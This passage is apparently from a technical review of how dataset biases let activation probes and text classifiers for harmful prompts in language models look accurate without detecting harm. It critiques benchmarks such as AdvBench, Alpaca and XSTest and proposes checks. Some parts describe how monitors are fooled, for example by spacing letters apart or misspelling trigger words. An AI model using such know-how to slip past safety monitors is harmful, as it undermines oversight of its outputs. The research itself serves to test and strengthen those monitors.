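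Naive Bayes can be used to calculate the effect on word weights. In the earlier example, each class has 6,000 words and the vocabulary has 4,000. Suppose "bomb" and "assassinate" each occur nine times in the harmful prompts and never in the benign ones. Each then has an estimated frequency of 10/10,000 in the harmful class and 1/10,000 in the benign class, and adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the score. A history question that contains both words starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of "harmful". The benign training prompts contain neither word, but that is not evidence that benign prompts with these words are rare among real users.

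Small samples make this worse. If one Alpaca instruction in 500 mentioned a crime or a weapon, a random sample of 100 would contain no such instruction 82% of the time. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which studies refusal in a reasoning model, compares 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 harmful requests.

#### The same problem in data from crowdworkers

A dataset's benign half can lack sensitive topics even if the same kind of people write both halves, as in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Crowdworkers wrote both parts, but Anthropic gave them different instructions for each and did not define harm.

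Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model on the helpful and harmful parts separately, and the only topic the two shared was general talk between a person and an assistant. The helpful part otherwise covered cooking, history and holidays, while the harmful part covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The helpful conversations also contained more words on average, so length is another cue to which part a conversation came from.

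Nobody had defined harm, so the crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harmful answers ranged from violent requests to questions such as whether time only flows forward. A classifier trained to tell the two parts apart would learn which instructions the crowdworker had received, and for the mildest attempts this has nothing to do with harm.

#### Why researchers still choose Alpaca

*INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against people who remove a model's tendency to refuse by editing its activations. It takes harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench. For benign prompts, it considers Alpaca, which it calls "topically distant", and a part of WildJailbreak that matches each harmful prompt with a benign one of similar content. After comparing combinations of harmful and benign sources, the paper settles on Alpaca.

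This choice may have been right for a defence that needs a clear contrast between refusing and complying. But a comparison like this selects whatever works best on the chosen objective, so a team that picked its benign prompts by probe accuracy would pick the ones easiest to tell apart from harmful prompts.

#### What happens to the threshold

A benign set without sensitive topics also leads to a threshold that is too low. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of a general instruction collection. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the benign prompts in a safety benchmark and 15% of the prompts in an over-refusal test set. Tsatsos advises resetting the threshold for each deployment and counting false positives on the prompts that the monitor will receive.

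To check for missing topics, one can count the benign prompts that contain each word on a list of sensitive words from outside the collection. If a word's count is zero, its weight doesn't reflect any benign use. A more direct test is to add alarming words to some of the benign prompts without changing what they ask for, and count how many the classifier flags. For example, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) takes an Alpaca request for synonyms of "happy" and adds that the user wants to "murder" them in an essay.

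### Commands, questions and final punctuation

Collections also differ in the form of their sentences. All 15 sample instructions from AdvBench are commands, and none ends in a punctuation mark. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and XSTest has many too, such as the one about killing a Python process. Alpaca mixes commands and questions, and its instructions normally end in a full stop or a question mark. Dolly includes plain questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood.

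Prompt length varies even within one collection. HarmBench's standard requests are a single sentence, while its contextual requests come with a passage of background text, so harmful prompts can look long or short depending on which part of HarmBench a researcher uses.

A feature such as sentence form can be associated with harm in one mixture of datasets and with harmlessness in another. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, then tested them on AdvBench. Probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions caught 0.4% to 15.2% of AdvBench's requests, while those trained with BeaverTails caught 12.1% to 43.4%. One plausible reason the ForbiddenQuestions probes missed so many is that their training data associated questions with harm and commands with harmlessness, so AdvBench's commands looked benign. Sentence form can't be the whole explanation, because the same probes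 correctly classified 89% to 95% of Dolly as harmless, and Dolly also has many questions.

#### Why the last token makes punctuation important

Many probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Without a chat template, the last token of an Alpaca instruction is usually "." or "?", and the last token of an AdvBench instruction is an ordinary word or a piece of one. The residual stream at a token starts as that token's embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up, so after ℓ layers the activation is

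x = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_ℓ

where e is the embedding and the u's are the layers' updates. The probe's score is therefore

s = w·e + w·(u₁ + … + u_ℓ) + b

The term w·e is the same for every prompt that ends in a question mark, whatever the prompt is about. If the benign prompts end in "." or "?" and the harmful ones don't, the probe only needs a w that gives those two embeddings low scores, which is easy to find with thousands of dimensions. Later updates can cancel part of the embedding, but they can also carry the same information forward.

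Suppose that 95% of benign prompts and 2% of harmful ones end in a punctuation mark. A classifier that checks only for the mark would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.02)/2 = 0.965. A word-count baseline that drops punctuation would not expose this shortcut.

This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' probes already reached 94% to 98% accuracy at the first layer. But the last token can also draw on earlier words at that layer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of punctuation.

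Cues of this kind are available even in an untrained model. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace measured how well directions in a language model separated BeaverTails from Alpaca at 39 points in its training. The AUROC was about 0.9 at the earliest points, including near random initialisation. When they had a language model reword the test prompts using different vocabulary, the AUROC at those early points fell to 0.6–0.8. The forum's automated filter rejected the post, so its figures need replication, but the test is easy to repeat. A probe that does well on an untrained copy of the model must be using the tokens themselves, because the model has not yet learned what they mean.

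#### Reading a template token instead

With a chat template, the probe can read one of the special tokens that follow the user's message. That token's embedding is the same for every prompt, so w·e becomes a constant and the direct cue disappears. Information about punctuation can still reach that token through attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones.

The choice of template token affects what else the probe picks up. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared two positions on Llama-3.1-8B, the marker that ends the user's message and the last token of the template. The probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench at the marker and 65.0% at the last token, but on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, it caught 71.4% at the marker and 29.1% at the last token.

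Zhao and colleagues found that the last template token is also where the model's decision to refuse is most visible. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* tested Latent Guard, a detector that uses Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction, on a request for synonyms of "murder". Llama-3-8B answered, and the detector flagged the request only when reading the last token of the instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused, objecting to the word "murder", and the detector flagged the request only when reading the template token. Moving the probe to the template can therefore replace a cue from the wording with a cue from the model's refusal.

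One can check for differences in form by tabulating, for each collection, the share of prompts that end in each punctuation mark, the share that open with a question word, and the median prompt length. Any feature that differs greatly between the classes is worth testing in a classifier that uses only that feature.

### Requests chosen because models refuse them

Safety researchers usually want prompts that a well-trained model should refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* justifies AdvBench's content on the grounds that most aligned models won't produce it if asked directly. In the paper's tests of 388 requests sent without any attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 complied with none.

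HarmBench took more care over its labels. Its team had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and several team members then wrote requests that they judged to violate laws or widely held norms. The team also made several passes to remove or alter requests with a plausible benign purpose, such as a request for encryption code, which could come from a ransomware author or an ordinary developer.

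This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the requests whose wording reveals the least about intent, so those that remain tend to state their purpose. One of the paper's examples of a good test request asks which way of making cocaine at home would be easiest "without getting caught". The last three words make the user's intent clear, but they also let a word-count classifier recognize the request as harmful.

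Some studies also filter instructions by how the model responds. *Beyond a Single Direction* keeps only harmful instructions that its model refuses, for both training and testing. This makes sense for studying refusal. But if someone uses this data to detect harm, the harmful instructions are exactly the refused ones, so no score on the data can show whether the probe has learned harm or refusal.

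Keeping only the requests a model refuses also shifts the wording toward explicit terms. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests in explicit terms and 40% of 500 in plain words. The filtered set has 475 explicit requests and 200 plain ones, so the explicit share rises from 50% to 70%. Repeating the filter with other models would raise it further.

A collection of only refused requests leaves out the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones a monitor is most needed for. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured activations along a refusal direction, in standard deviations of the scores of 10,000 benign prompts. Harmful requests that the model answered scored 2.5 to 3.1, and those it refused scored 6.3 to 8.3. Scores along a harmfulness direction followed the same pattern. In one part of the test, with the threshold set to flag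 1% of the benign prompts, the refusal direction flagged 94% of the refused requests and 27% of the answered ones. A benchmark of only refused requests would have given a detection rate of 94%.

This choice is the hardest to spot with a word-count classifier, because a classifier fitted to the collection can't reveal what the collection lacks. But if a short list of trigger words from outside the collection covers nearly all the harmful prompts, harmful requests in plain words are probably missing. A better check is to run the prompts through the target model and report the probe's detection rate separately for requests the model answers and requests it refuses. If the model answers almost none of the harmful prompts, the collection can't be used to estimate how well the probe would detect the ones that get through.

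### The choices and how to check for them

| Choice | Trace in a word-count classifier | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label has its own source | Terms lose their weight when one collection is left out; two benign collections are easy to tell apart | Leave one collection out at a time; score two benign collections against each other | Take both labels from every source |
| A model writes harmful prompts from a few examples | Stock phrases with large weights; a learning curve that flattens early | List each prompt's nearest neighbour; compare random and grouped folds | Keep one prompt per group of near-duplicates; use more writers and more starting examples |
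| Benign prompts avoid sensitive topics | Topic words get large weights because no benign prompt contains them | Count benign prompts containing each sensitive word; add alarming words to benign prompts | Add benign prompts on the same topics |
| Sentence forms differ | Opening words, length or punctuation predict the label alone; word counts may miss punctuation | Tabulate form by collection; fit one-feature classifiers; test a probe on an untrained model | Write both classes in the same mix of forms; standardise final punctuation |
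| Harmful prompts are ones that models refuse | Trigger words cover nearly all harmful prompts | Report detection separately for answered and refused requests | Add harmful requests in plain words, including ones the model answers |

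## Testing whether a probe relies on the same cues

If alarming words and harm always occur together in a collection, a classifier that looks for the words and one that recognises harm will agree on every prompt, however many are tested. They disagree only on harmless prompts that contain alarming words and harmful prompts that don't, and the collection has neither.

| Test prompt | Classifier that detects alarming words | Classifier that detects harm |
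|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | flags it | flags it |
| Harmless, plain words | passes it | passes it |
| Harmless, alarming words | flags it | passes it |
| Harmful, plain words | passes it | flags it |

Prompts like those in the last two rows can come from another collection, where wording and harm no longer coincide, or from editing existing prompts so that only the wording or only the harm changes. When both classifiers are tested on these prompts, the weights, layer and threshold have to stay as they were after training, because refitting lets a classifier learn the new prompts' cues.

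The word-count classifier should be tested on the same new prompts as the probe. If the probe fails on them, it learned something specific to its training data, but that could be topic, prompt length or the model's tendency to refuse. If the word-count classifier also fails, wording becomes a more likely explanation.

### Transfer to other harmful collections

Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca plus either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from their training mixtures but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, depending on the model and the datasets. Wang and colleagues withdrew the paper in November 2025, citing errors in the experimental procedure, posted a revised version a month later and published it in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The figures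 above come from the revision.

AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so an accuracy of 34% on it is the share that the probe flags at its default threshold, which doesn't mean the probe is worse than guessing. A probe can miss most of a new harmful collection while still scoring most of its prompts above benign ones. For example, if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and a probe classifies 99% of each class correctly, its threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average benign score. If it flags 34% of a new harmful collection, those prompts average 0.41 standard deviations below the threshold. That is still 1.91 above the benign average and gives an AUROC of 0.91 against the same benign prompts, so this probe mainly needs a new threshold.

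The same calculation gives worse results for the probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions. They caught 0.4% to 15.2% of AdvBench, which corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.41 to 0.82, so a shifted threshold can't fully explain the low detection rates. AUROCs against held-out benign prompts would have tested this without assuming normally distributed scores.

Wang and colleagues also varied the layer and the type of model. The table gives the share of AdvBench flagged by probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails.

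| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Last layer, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |

They correctly emphasise that probes fail at every layer, and conclude that probes rely on superficial patterns at any depth. But on all three models, probes on the middle and last layers caught 8 to 18 percentage points more than probes on the first, which suggests that later processing helped a little. They also describe the instruction-tuned models as marginally better than the base models. That holds only for Gemma, by about one point, while the base versions of Llama and Qwen did better by 5.0 and 2.3 points, so safety training made no consistent difference.

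#### Whether questions and commands explain the failure

ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and AdvBench contains commands, which may explain part of the failure, but the probes can't have relied only on whether a prompt was a question. If a quarter of Alpaca's prompts were questions, a classifier that flagged every question would be right on all of ForbiddenQuestions and three quarters of Alpaca, which is 87.5% of a balanced test. The probes were right more than 98% of the time, so they must also have used topic, vocabulary or something else.

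Even a secondary cue can greatly reduce a probe's detection rate on a new dataset. Nearly all AdvBench prompts are commands, so a probe that scores commands somewhat lower will lower nearly all of their scores together, which can push the whole collection below a fixed threshold. This may explain the very low detection rates of the ForbiddenQuestions probes, but the transfer results can't confirm it because AdvBench differs from the training prompts in many ways besides being phrased as commands.

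One test is to rewrite AdvBench's commands as questions with the same content ("Write a guide to X" becomes "How do I X?") and apply the same probe. If detection rises from 10% to 80%, sentence form caused most of the failure. If it barely changes, the difference in topics or in the definition of harm is a better explanation. Alpaca's commands need the same rewriting, to check whether the probe now flags harmless requests phrased as questions.

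#### The missing word-count transfer

Wang and colleagues report results for their word-count classifier, naive Bayes, only on held-out prompts from the mixtures it was trained on. Their argument that probes and word counts rely on similar patterns therefore depends on the two scoring about the same in the setting where similar scores are least informative. They show that the probes transfer badly, but not that naive Bayes transfers badly in the same way.

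Running naive Bayes on AdvBench would have taken seconds. If it flagged 40% of the prompts and a probe also flagged 40%, the share flagged by both would help show whether they relied on the same cues. If their decisions were unrelated, that share would be about 16%, so an overlap of 35% would be good evidence of shared cues. Some overlap above 16% would occur even without shared cues, because some harmful requests are more blatant than others. When Tsatsos transferred probes and a text classifier from XSTest to OR-Bench, the probes outperformed the text classifier on all four models, though only slightly on one.

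### Prompts with the harmful content swapped out

Editing prompts controls for the source of the data, which testing transfer between datasets can't do. Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure and word count. A probe that detects harm should classify the edited prompts as benign.

The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly and still flagged the rest. On Gemma-3-4b the result didn't depend on the type of probe. The support-vector machine, logistic regression and neural network all scored 99.0% on ordinary held-out prompts and about 23% to 30% on the edited ones.

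This suggests that the probes relied more on phrasing than on trigger words. A probe that responded only to words like "bomb" or "launder" should have classified most of the edited prompts as harmless, since those words were gone. The edited prompts kept the framing of the original requests, such as an opening command or a reference to a step-by-step guide, and the probes apparently treated that framing as a sign of harm.

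#### The quality of the edits

The instructions for the edits leave room for other explanations. They call for replacements that sound or look like the original word, with the examples "bomb" to "book" and "launder money" to "lauder clothes". "Lauder" isn't an English word, so a reader would probably take it for a misspelling of "launder", and a language model might too. People do misspell words to get past filters, so a probe that flags such a prompt isn't clearly wrong.

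Similar spelling can also leave part of the trigger word in the prompt, because a rare word such as "lauder" may split into tokens that overlap with those of the word it replaced. The instructions require the model to remove the harmful content while preserving the original meaning, and these goals conflict. Some prompts may have stayed mildly harmful, particularly if a phrase like "without getting caught" remained after the edit.

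Anyone repeating the experiment could check the edits with little effort by reading a random sample of 100 and recording how many are harmless and make sense. They could also ask the language model itself whether each edited prompt is harmful, as Wang and colleagues did with the unedited collections, and compute the probe's false-positive rate only on edits that they found harmless and the model labeled harmless.

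#### What the rewording shows

Wang and colleagues then had a language model reword the swapped prompts, keeping the meaning but changing the sentence patterns. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. On Gemma, the support-vector machine reached 82.7% and the neural network 90.2%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, because accuracy rose when those patterns changed.

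The rewording probably changed more than the patterns. Its instructions call for text that makes sense and flows naturally, so a phrase like "lauder clothes" may have become "wash clothes", and part of the improvement could come from fixing nonsense. A language model also rewrites text in its own style. Since an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca, a probe trained with Alpaca as the benign class might classify any fluent, model-written instruction as benign.

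A control would separate these explanations. The same model, with the same instructions, would reword the original harmful prompts, and the probe should still flag them. If it passes most of those too, the high accuracy on the reworded benign prompts shows only that rewording lowers the score of any prompt. The full experiment has four cells:

| | Original phrasing | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | should flag | should flag |
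| Harmless content | should pass | should pass |

The difference between rows measures how much the probe responds to content, and the difference between columns measures how much it responds to phrasing. The word-count classifier can be tested on the same four cells.

#### Edits that hide text from the probe

In another editing experiment, Schwarz put a space between all the letters of each request, or an underscore after every letter. A reader willing to decode the edited text can still recover its meaning. Schwarz gave Qwen 2.5 32B each of 151 matched pairs twice, once in each order, and asked which request would be more harmful to fulfil.

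The model chose correctly in 295 of 302 cases before the edits, 297 with spaces and 295 with underscores. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. The probe appears to depend on normal spelling while the model doesn't, though some of the drop may come from text the probe never received. Splitting words into letters makes a prompt much longer in tokens, and the probe reads only the first 64. Every edited request ran past that limit, while the model got the whole text. Schwarz reports this confound. A milder edit that spaced out only function words left the AUROC at 0.821.

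### Removing predictive words, and AUROCs below 0.5

A third kind of edit deletes the words that predict the label. *The Illusion of Intent*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that this edit reduced the AUROC of probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. It concludes that the probes were effectively sophisticated keyword counters.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score benign prompts higher than harmful ones, and below 0.10 it does so in more than 90% of benign-harmful pairs. Reversing the sign of every score would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90, so a probe at 0.10 still separates the classes well, but in the wrong direction.

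Once the keywords are deleted from the prompts, a pure keyword counter gives every prompt about the same score, so its AUROC should be near 0.5. For the AUROC to fall to 0.10, something else in the edited prompts has to push benign scores well above harmful ones.

This can happen when a probe combines a strong cue with a weaker one that works in the opposite direction. Suppose trigger words raise the average score of harmful prompts by 6 standard deviations relative to the benign average, and another feature, such as prompt length, lowers it by 2. The net gap of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998. Without the trigger words, the gap is −2 and the AUROC is 0.08.

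The procedure for removing words can also produce a reversal. Deleting predictive words only from the harmful prompts lets benign prompts that contain "kill" or "attack" outscore them. Dropping whole prompts that contain predictive words leaves only atypical harmful prompts. The abstract doesn't describe the procedure, so the result is good evidence that the probes depended heavily on wording but weak evidence that they used nothing else. A control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen words from both classes would help.

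A cue can also reverse between two copies of the same datasets. The AdvBench instructions printed in the original paper have no final punctuation, while Alpaca's usually have it. In the copies that Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts had final punctuation. Final punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped it from all prompts. A probe trained on one copy and tested on the other would learn a strong cue that predicts the wrong label.

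### Both classifiers on matched pairs

Schwarz trained both the probes and the word-count baselines on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on the 70 matched pairs, fixing all settings and thresholds beforehand. A request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised response to an attack would make such a pair, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary but ask for different actions.

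Qwen 2.5 32B drafted 140 candidate pairs, two for each of 70 slots, with 20 to 38 words in each request. Schwarz labelled a request harmful only if fulfilling it would materially enable harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone wasn't enough. Of the 140 pairs, 132 passed the first review, which was blind to the intended labels and to any probe results.

The table shows results for five probes and two text classifiers. A pair counts as correctly ordered if its harmful request scores higher than its harmless one.

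| | AUROC, AdvBench against safe XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in correct order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 | 48 |
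| Words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 | 41 of 70 | 51 | 46 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 49 of 70 | 55 | 56 |

The probes' smaller drop is evidence that they track more than vocabulary, but the pair-ordering results support this less strongly for Llama's probe, the weakest. It put 83% of pairs in the right order (confidence interval 74% to 91%), and the character classifier put 70% in the right order (59% to 80%), so their intervals overlap. For the three probes at 93%, the interval starts at 86%, above the top of the character classifier's.

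As monitors, the probes were nearly useless on these prompts. They wrongly flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests.

#### Why good ordering within pairs doesn't give a usable threshold

A probe can order nearly every pair correctly and still have no threshold that separates harmful from harmless requests, because topic can raise or lower both scores in a pair together. Suppose a malware pair scores 9 for the harmful request and 8 for the harmless one, and a tax pair scores 6 and 5. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request outscores the harmful tax request. A threshold of 7 flags both malware requests and neither tax request. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.75.

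Schwarz's probes behave as if their scores depended more on alarming subject matter than on the harmfulness of the request. To rule out a poor choice of threshold as the explanation, Schwarz also chose new thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and applied them to the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33% for the probes, compared with 44% and 50% for the text classifiers. Guessing would give 50%.

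#### Different ways of fitting the same probe

The probes flagged nearly all the harmless requests partly because of how Schwarz fitted them. The main probes use the difference between the average harmful and benign activations. Logistic regression on the same activations and 200 prompts raised the AUROC on the pairs to between 0.799 and 0.893. It flagged only 1 to 5 of the 70 harmless requests, but it caught only 30 to 47 of the harmful ones. More flexible classifiers made similar errors.

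Probes trained on identical data failed in opposite ways, although all had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on the original test. A paper that reports only the false-positive rate or only the detection rate on matched pairs could make a failing probe look good.

#### How much weight the result can bear

The drop also occurs beyond the 70 pairs. On three other sets totaling 380 pairs, every probe's AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the AdvBench test. Two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are community versions edited to remove the tendency to refuse, but the unmodified models show the same pattern.

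The pairs aren't perfectly matched. When Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol audit all four sets, it agreed with 94.2% of the labels but judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72.1% of pairs. The remaining differences in phrasing probably explain why text classifiers trained on the pairs themselves did well.

Length could also have contributed to the false positives. The probe takes the largest value of each activation coordinate over all tokens, so an extra token can raise a maximum but never lower it. Longer prompts therefore score higher if the probe's positive weights dominate and lower if the negative ones do. Requests of 20 to 38 words are longer than many XSTest questions, so their length may have pushed both prompts in a pair over the threshold. Averaging over tokens, or testing on XSTest-style questions padded to 30 words, would show whether this happened.

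An advantage over word counts also doesn't prove that the probes are better at detecting harm, because they may only be better at handling words missing from the training data. A word that doesn't occur in the 200 training prompts has no weight in the text classifiers, but a language model may represent it much like a related word that does. A text classifier built on sentence embeddings, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, would be a fairer baseline. Schwarz trained one on the matched pairs, where it reached 0.908, but didn't train one on AdvBench and Alpaca for the transfer test.

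### Why false-positive rates on XSTest disagree

Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, and they treat this as evidence that probes react to trigger words. Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 3 of the same 250 prompts, or 1.2%. These results are compatible because the two experiments differ in nearly everything that determines a false-positive rate.

Schwarz set the threshold just below most AdvBench scores. AdvBench prompts scored far above XSTest's safe prompts, so this threshold is strict for XSTest. Wang and colleagues' support-vector machine places its boundary between the two training classes, which usually puts the threshold lower relative to the harmful scores.

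The harmful training prompts probably matter too. A probe that had learned from AdvBench to associate commands with harm would give XSTest's many questions low scores for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues don't state which mixture they used for the XSTest test. If the harmful half was BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, an alarming question would look much more like the harmful training prompts. The two papers' probes also read different token positions.

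A low rate of flagged safe prompts on XSTest proves little about whether a probe relies on keywords. Schwarz's text classifiers flagged only 12 and 2 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8% and 0.8%), even though counting words cannot distinguish killing a process from killing a person.

Another detector in Schwarz's paper falls within Wang and colleagues' range. It compares the model's activations during answer generation with stored examples of harmful and harmless text, using a fixed threshold of zero. On three models, it flagged 158 to 175 of the safe XSTest prompts, or 63% to 70%.

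A probe's false-positive rate on XSTest is hard to interpret without its detection rate on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts at the same threshold. If Schwarz's probes also flagged few of the unsafe prompts, the low false-positive rate would show only that they score both safe and unsafe XSTest prompts lower than AdvBench prompts. Schwarz tested only the safe prompts, so the published results can't rule this out.

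### The case that harmful intent is decodable

Llorente-Saguer concludes, much more favourably than Wang and colleagues, that a linear probe can recover harmful intent from activations across model families. The probes were trained on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and transferred to HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

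| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against safe XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Llorente-Saguer's lowest AUROC for any single model on the new harmful collections was 0.941, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of AdvBench. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since AUROC doesn't reflect the shifts in score that make a fixed threshold fail. Another part comes from the direction of transfer. Llorente-Saguer tested transfer from AdvBench to HarmBench, whose designers modelled some of its requests on AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues tested transfer to AdvBench from collections of a different kind.

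Llorente-Saguer also tested whether the probes were detecting the model's tendency to refuse. Editing that tendency out of a model's weights changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, so the probes' signal doesn't depend on it. Llorente-Saguer also deleted the probe's direction from the activations of four instruction-tuned models and fitted a new probe to what was left. The average AUROC dropped to 0.598, so the information separating the classes was concentrated in one direction at that layer.

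None of these tests separates harm from vocabulary. Models process the word "steal" whether or not they tend to refuse, and a direction for alarming words could be as concentrated as a direction for harm. The paper's simple baselines were a random direction, the main axis of variation among benign prompts, and how predictable the prompt was to the model. It includes no word-count classifier, so it is unclear how much of the HarmBench scores wording alone could achieve. Schwarz's main probes, whose AUROC fell on the matched pairs, are adapted from Llorente-Saguer's and trained on the same two datasets.

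#### What models do when asked directly

A model may judge prompts well even when a probe on its activations fails. Wang and colleagues' models recognised nearly all the harmful prompts when asked, though trigger words could have helped them. Schwarz asked Qwen 2.5 32B to pick the harmful request from each of 151 matched pairs, which is harder to do by counting words. The model was right in 98% of presentations, and in both orders for 144 pairs. The probe on the same model ordered 132 pairs correctly. Choosing between two requests is easier than judging one alone, and if a Qwen model also drafted some of these pairs, as one did for the set of 70, the text may have been easy for it to judge. Even so, the model had access to a distinction that the probe captured only in part.

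Better probes can recover more of the distinction. Schwarz trained classifiers on the 70 matched pairs. Without retraining, they reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets. Because the classifiers learned from matched pairs, this shows that the activations contain the distinction in a form that carries over to new pairs, at least those produced by similar methods.

Schwarz trained probes on a broader collection of 3,008 requests, covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, with a method that accounts for how activations vary within each class. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs without using any labels from them. With thresholds set on separate prompts from the same collection, they correctly flagged 66 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 11 to 18 of the harmless ones, compared with 48 to 69 for the original probes.

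The broader data may not explain all of the improvement, because these probes also used the chat template, a different layer and a different way of combining tokens. Schwarz also chose this method after seeing that it ranked the pairs well, so the result may overstate how well it works. On the three other sets of pairs, the same probes at the same thresholds caught between 81% and 91% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of harmless ones.

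## Repairing an existing collection by filtering, reweighting or training

Researchers sometimes can't write new prompts because the money has run out or published results already depend on the collection. They can still filter or reweight the existing prompts, or change how they train the probe on them.

### Deleting, adding and weighting prompts

The example collection has 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, and "hack" occurs in 38 harmful and 2 benign ones. Deleting 36 of those 38 harmful prompts balances the word but removes 7% of the harmful class. Balancing "write", which occurs in 260 harmful and 140 benign prompts, could remove another 120. Rare words are a bigger problem, because a word found in five harmful prompts and no benign ones is balanced only once all five are deleted. Most prompts contain some rare word, so balancing the whole vocabulary exactly would delete nearly every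 prompt. Balancing only the words that the single-word test flags is more practical.

Adding 36 benign prompts that contain "hack" keeps all the existing data but requires a source of such prompts, such as a chat log. For *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) collected harmless chemistry questions for a test set by searching WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, for more than 80 chemistry terms. They used a language model to confirm that the matches were harmless, checked them by hand, and kept 895. The same search for "hack" would probably return many "life hacks", which differ from the harmful prompts in topic as well as intent. The classifier could also learn the style of the new source. If all 36 prompts came from XSTest, for example, it could learn that questions containing "hack" are benign.

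Giving each of the two benign prompts a weight of 19 also makes the total 38 on each side, without adding or removing prompts. In logistic regression, the weight multiplies the prompt's term in the loss. But there are still only two benign prompts, and every other word in them also counts 19 times. If one asks how to hack together a bookshelf, "bookshelf" becomes as strong a sign of harmlessness as a word found in 19 benign prompts. A wrong label on that prompt would count 19 times too.

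| | Harmful with "hack" | Benign with "hack" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 38 | 2 | |
| Delete | 2 | 2 | 36 harmful prompts lost |
| Add | 38 | 38 | 36 benign prompts from another source |
| Weight | 38 | 2, each counted 19 times | two prompts stand in for 38 |

Weighting may have little effect on a probe. A probe usually classifies every training prompt correctly by a wide margin, so the loss on the two benign prompts is close to zero even when multiplied by 19. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis by Sagawa and others that favours deleting examples from the larger group over weighting up the smaller one in models with more parameters than they need.

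Weighting a test set is even riskier. If the probe flags one of the two benign "hack" prompts, the false-positive rate rises by 3.5 percentage points with weighting, compared with 0.2 without it.

### Why word pairs survive

Suppose the researcher adds the 36 benign prompts, so that "hack" occurs 38 times in each class and no longer distinguishes them on its own. "Hack into" might still occur in 30 harmful prompts and only one benign prompt. A rule that flags "hack into" would classify 67 of the 76 prompts correctly.

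Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate the problem with a training set of four two-word film reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once in each class, so a logistic regression on single words would give every word a weight of zero, but each pair predicts its label perfectly. A model that memorised the pairs would get "not very good" wrong, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess on "good" alone.

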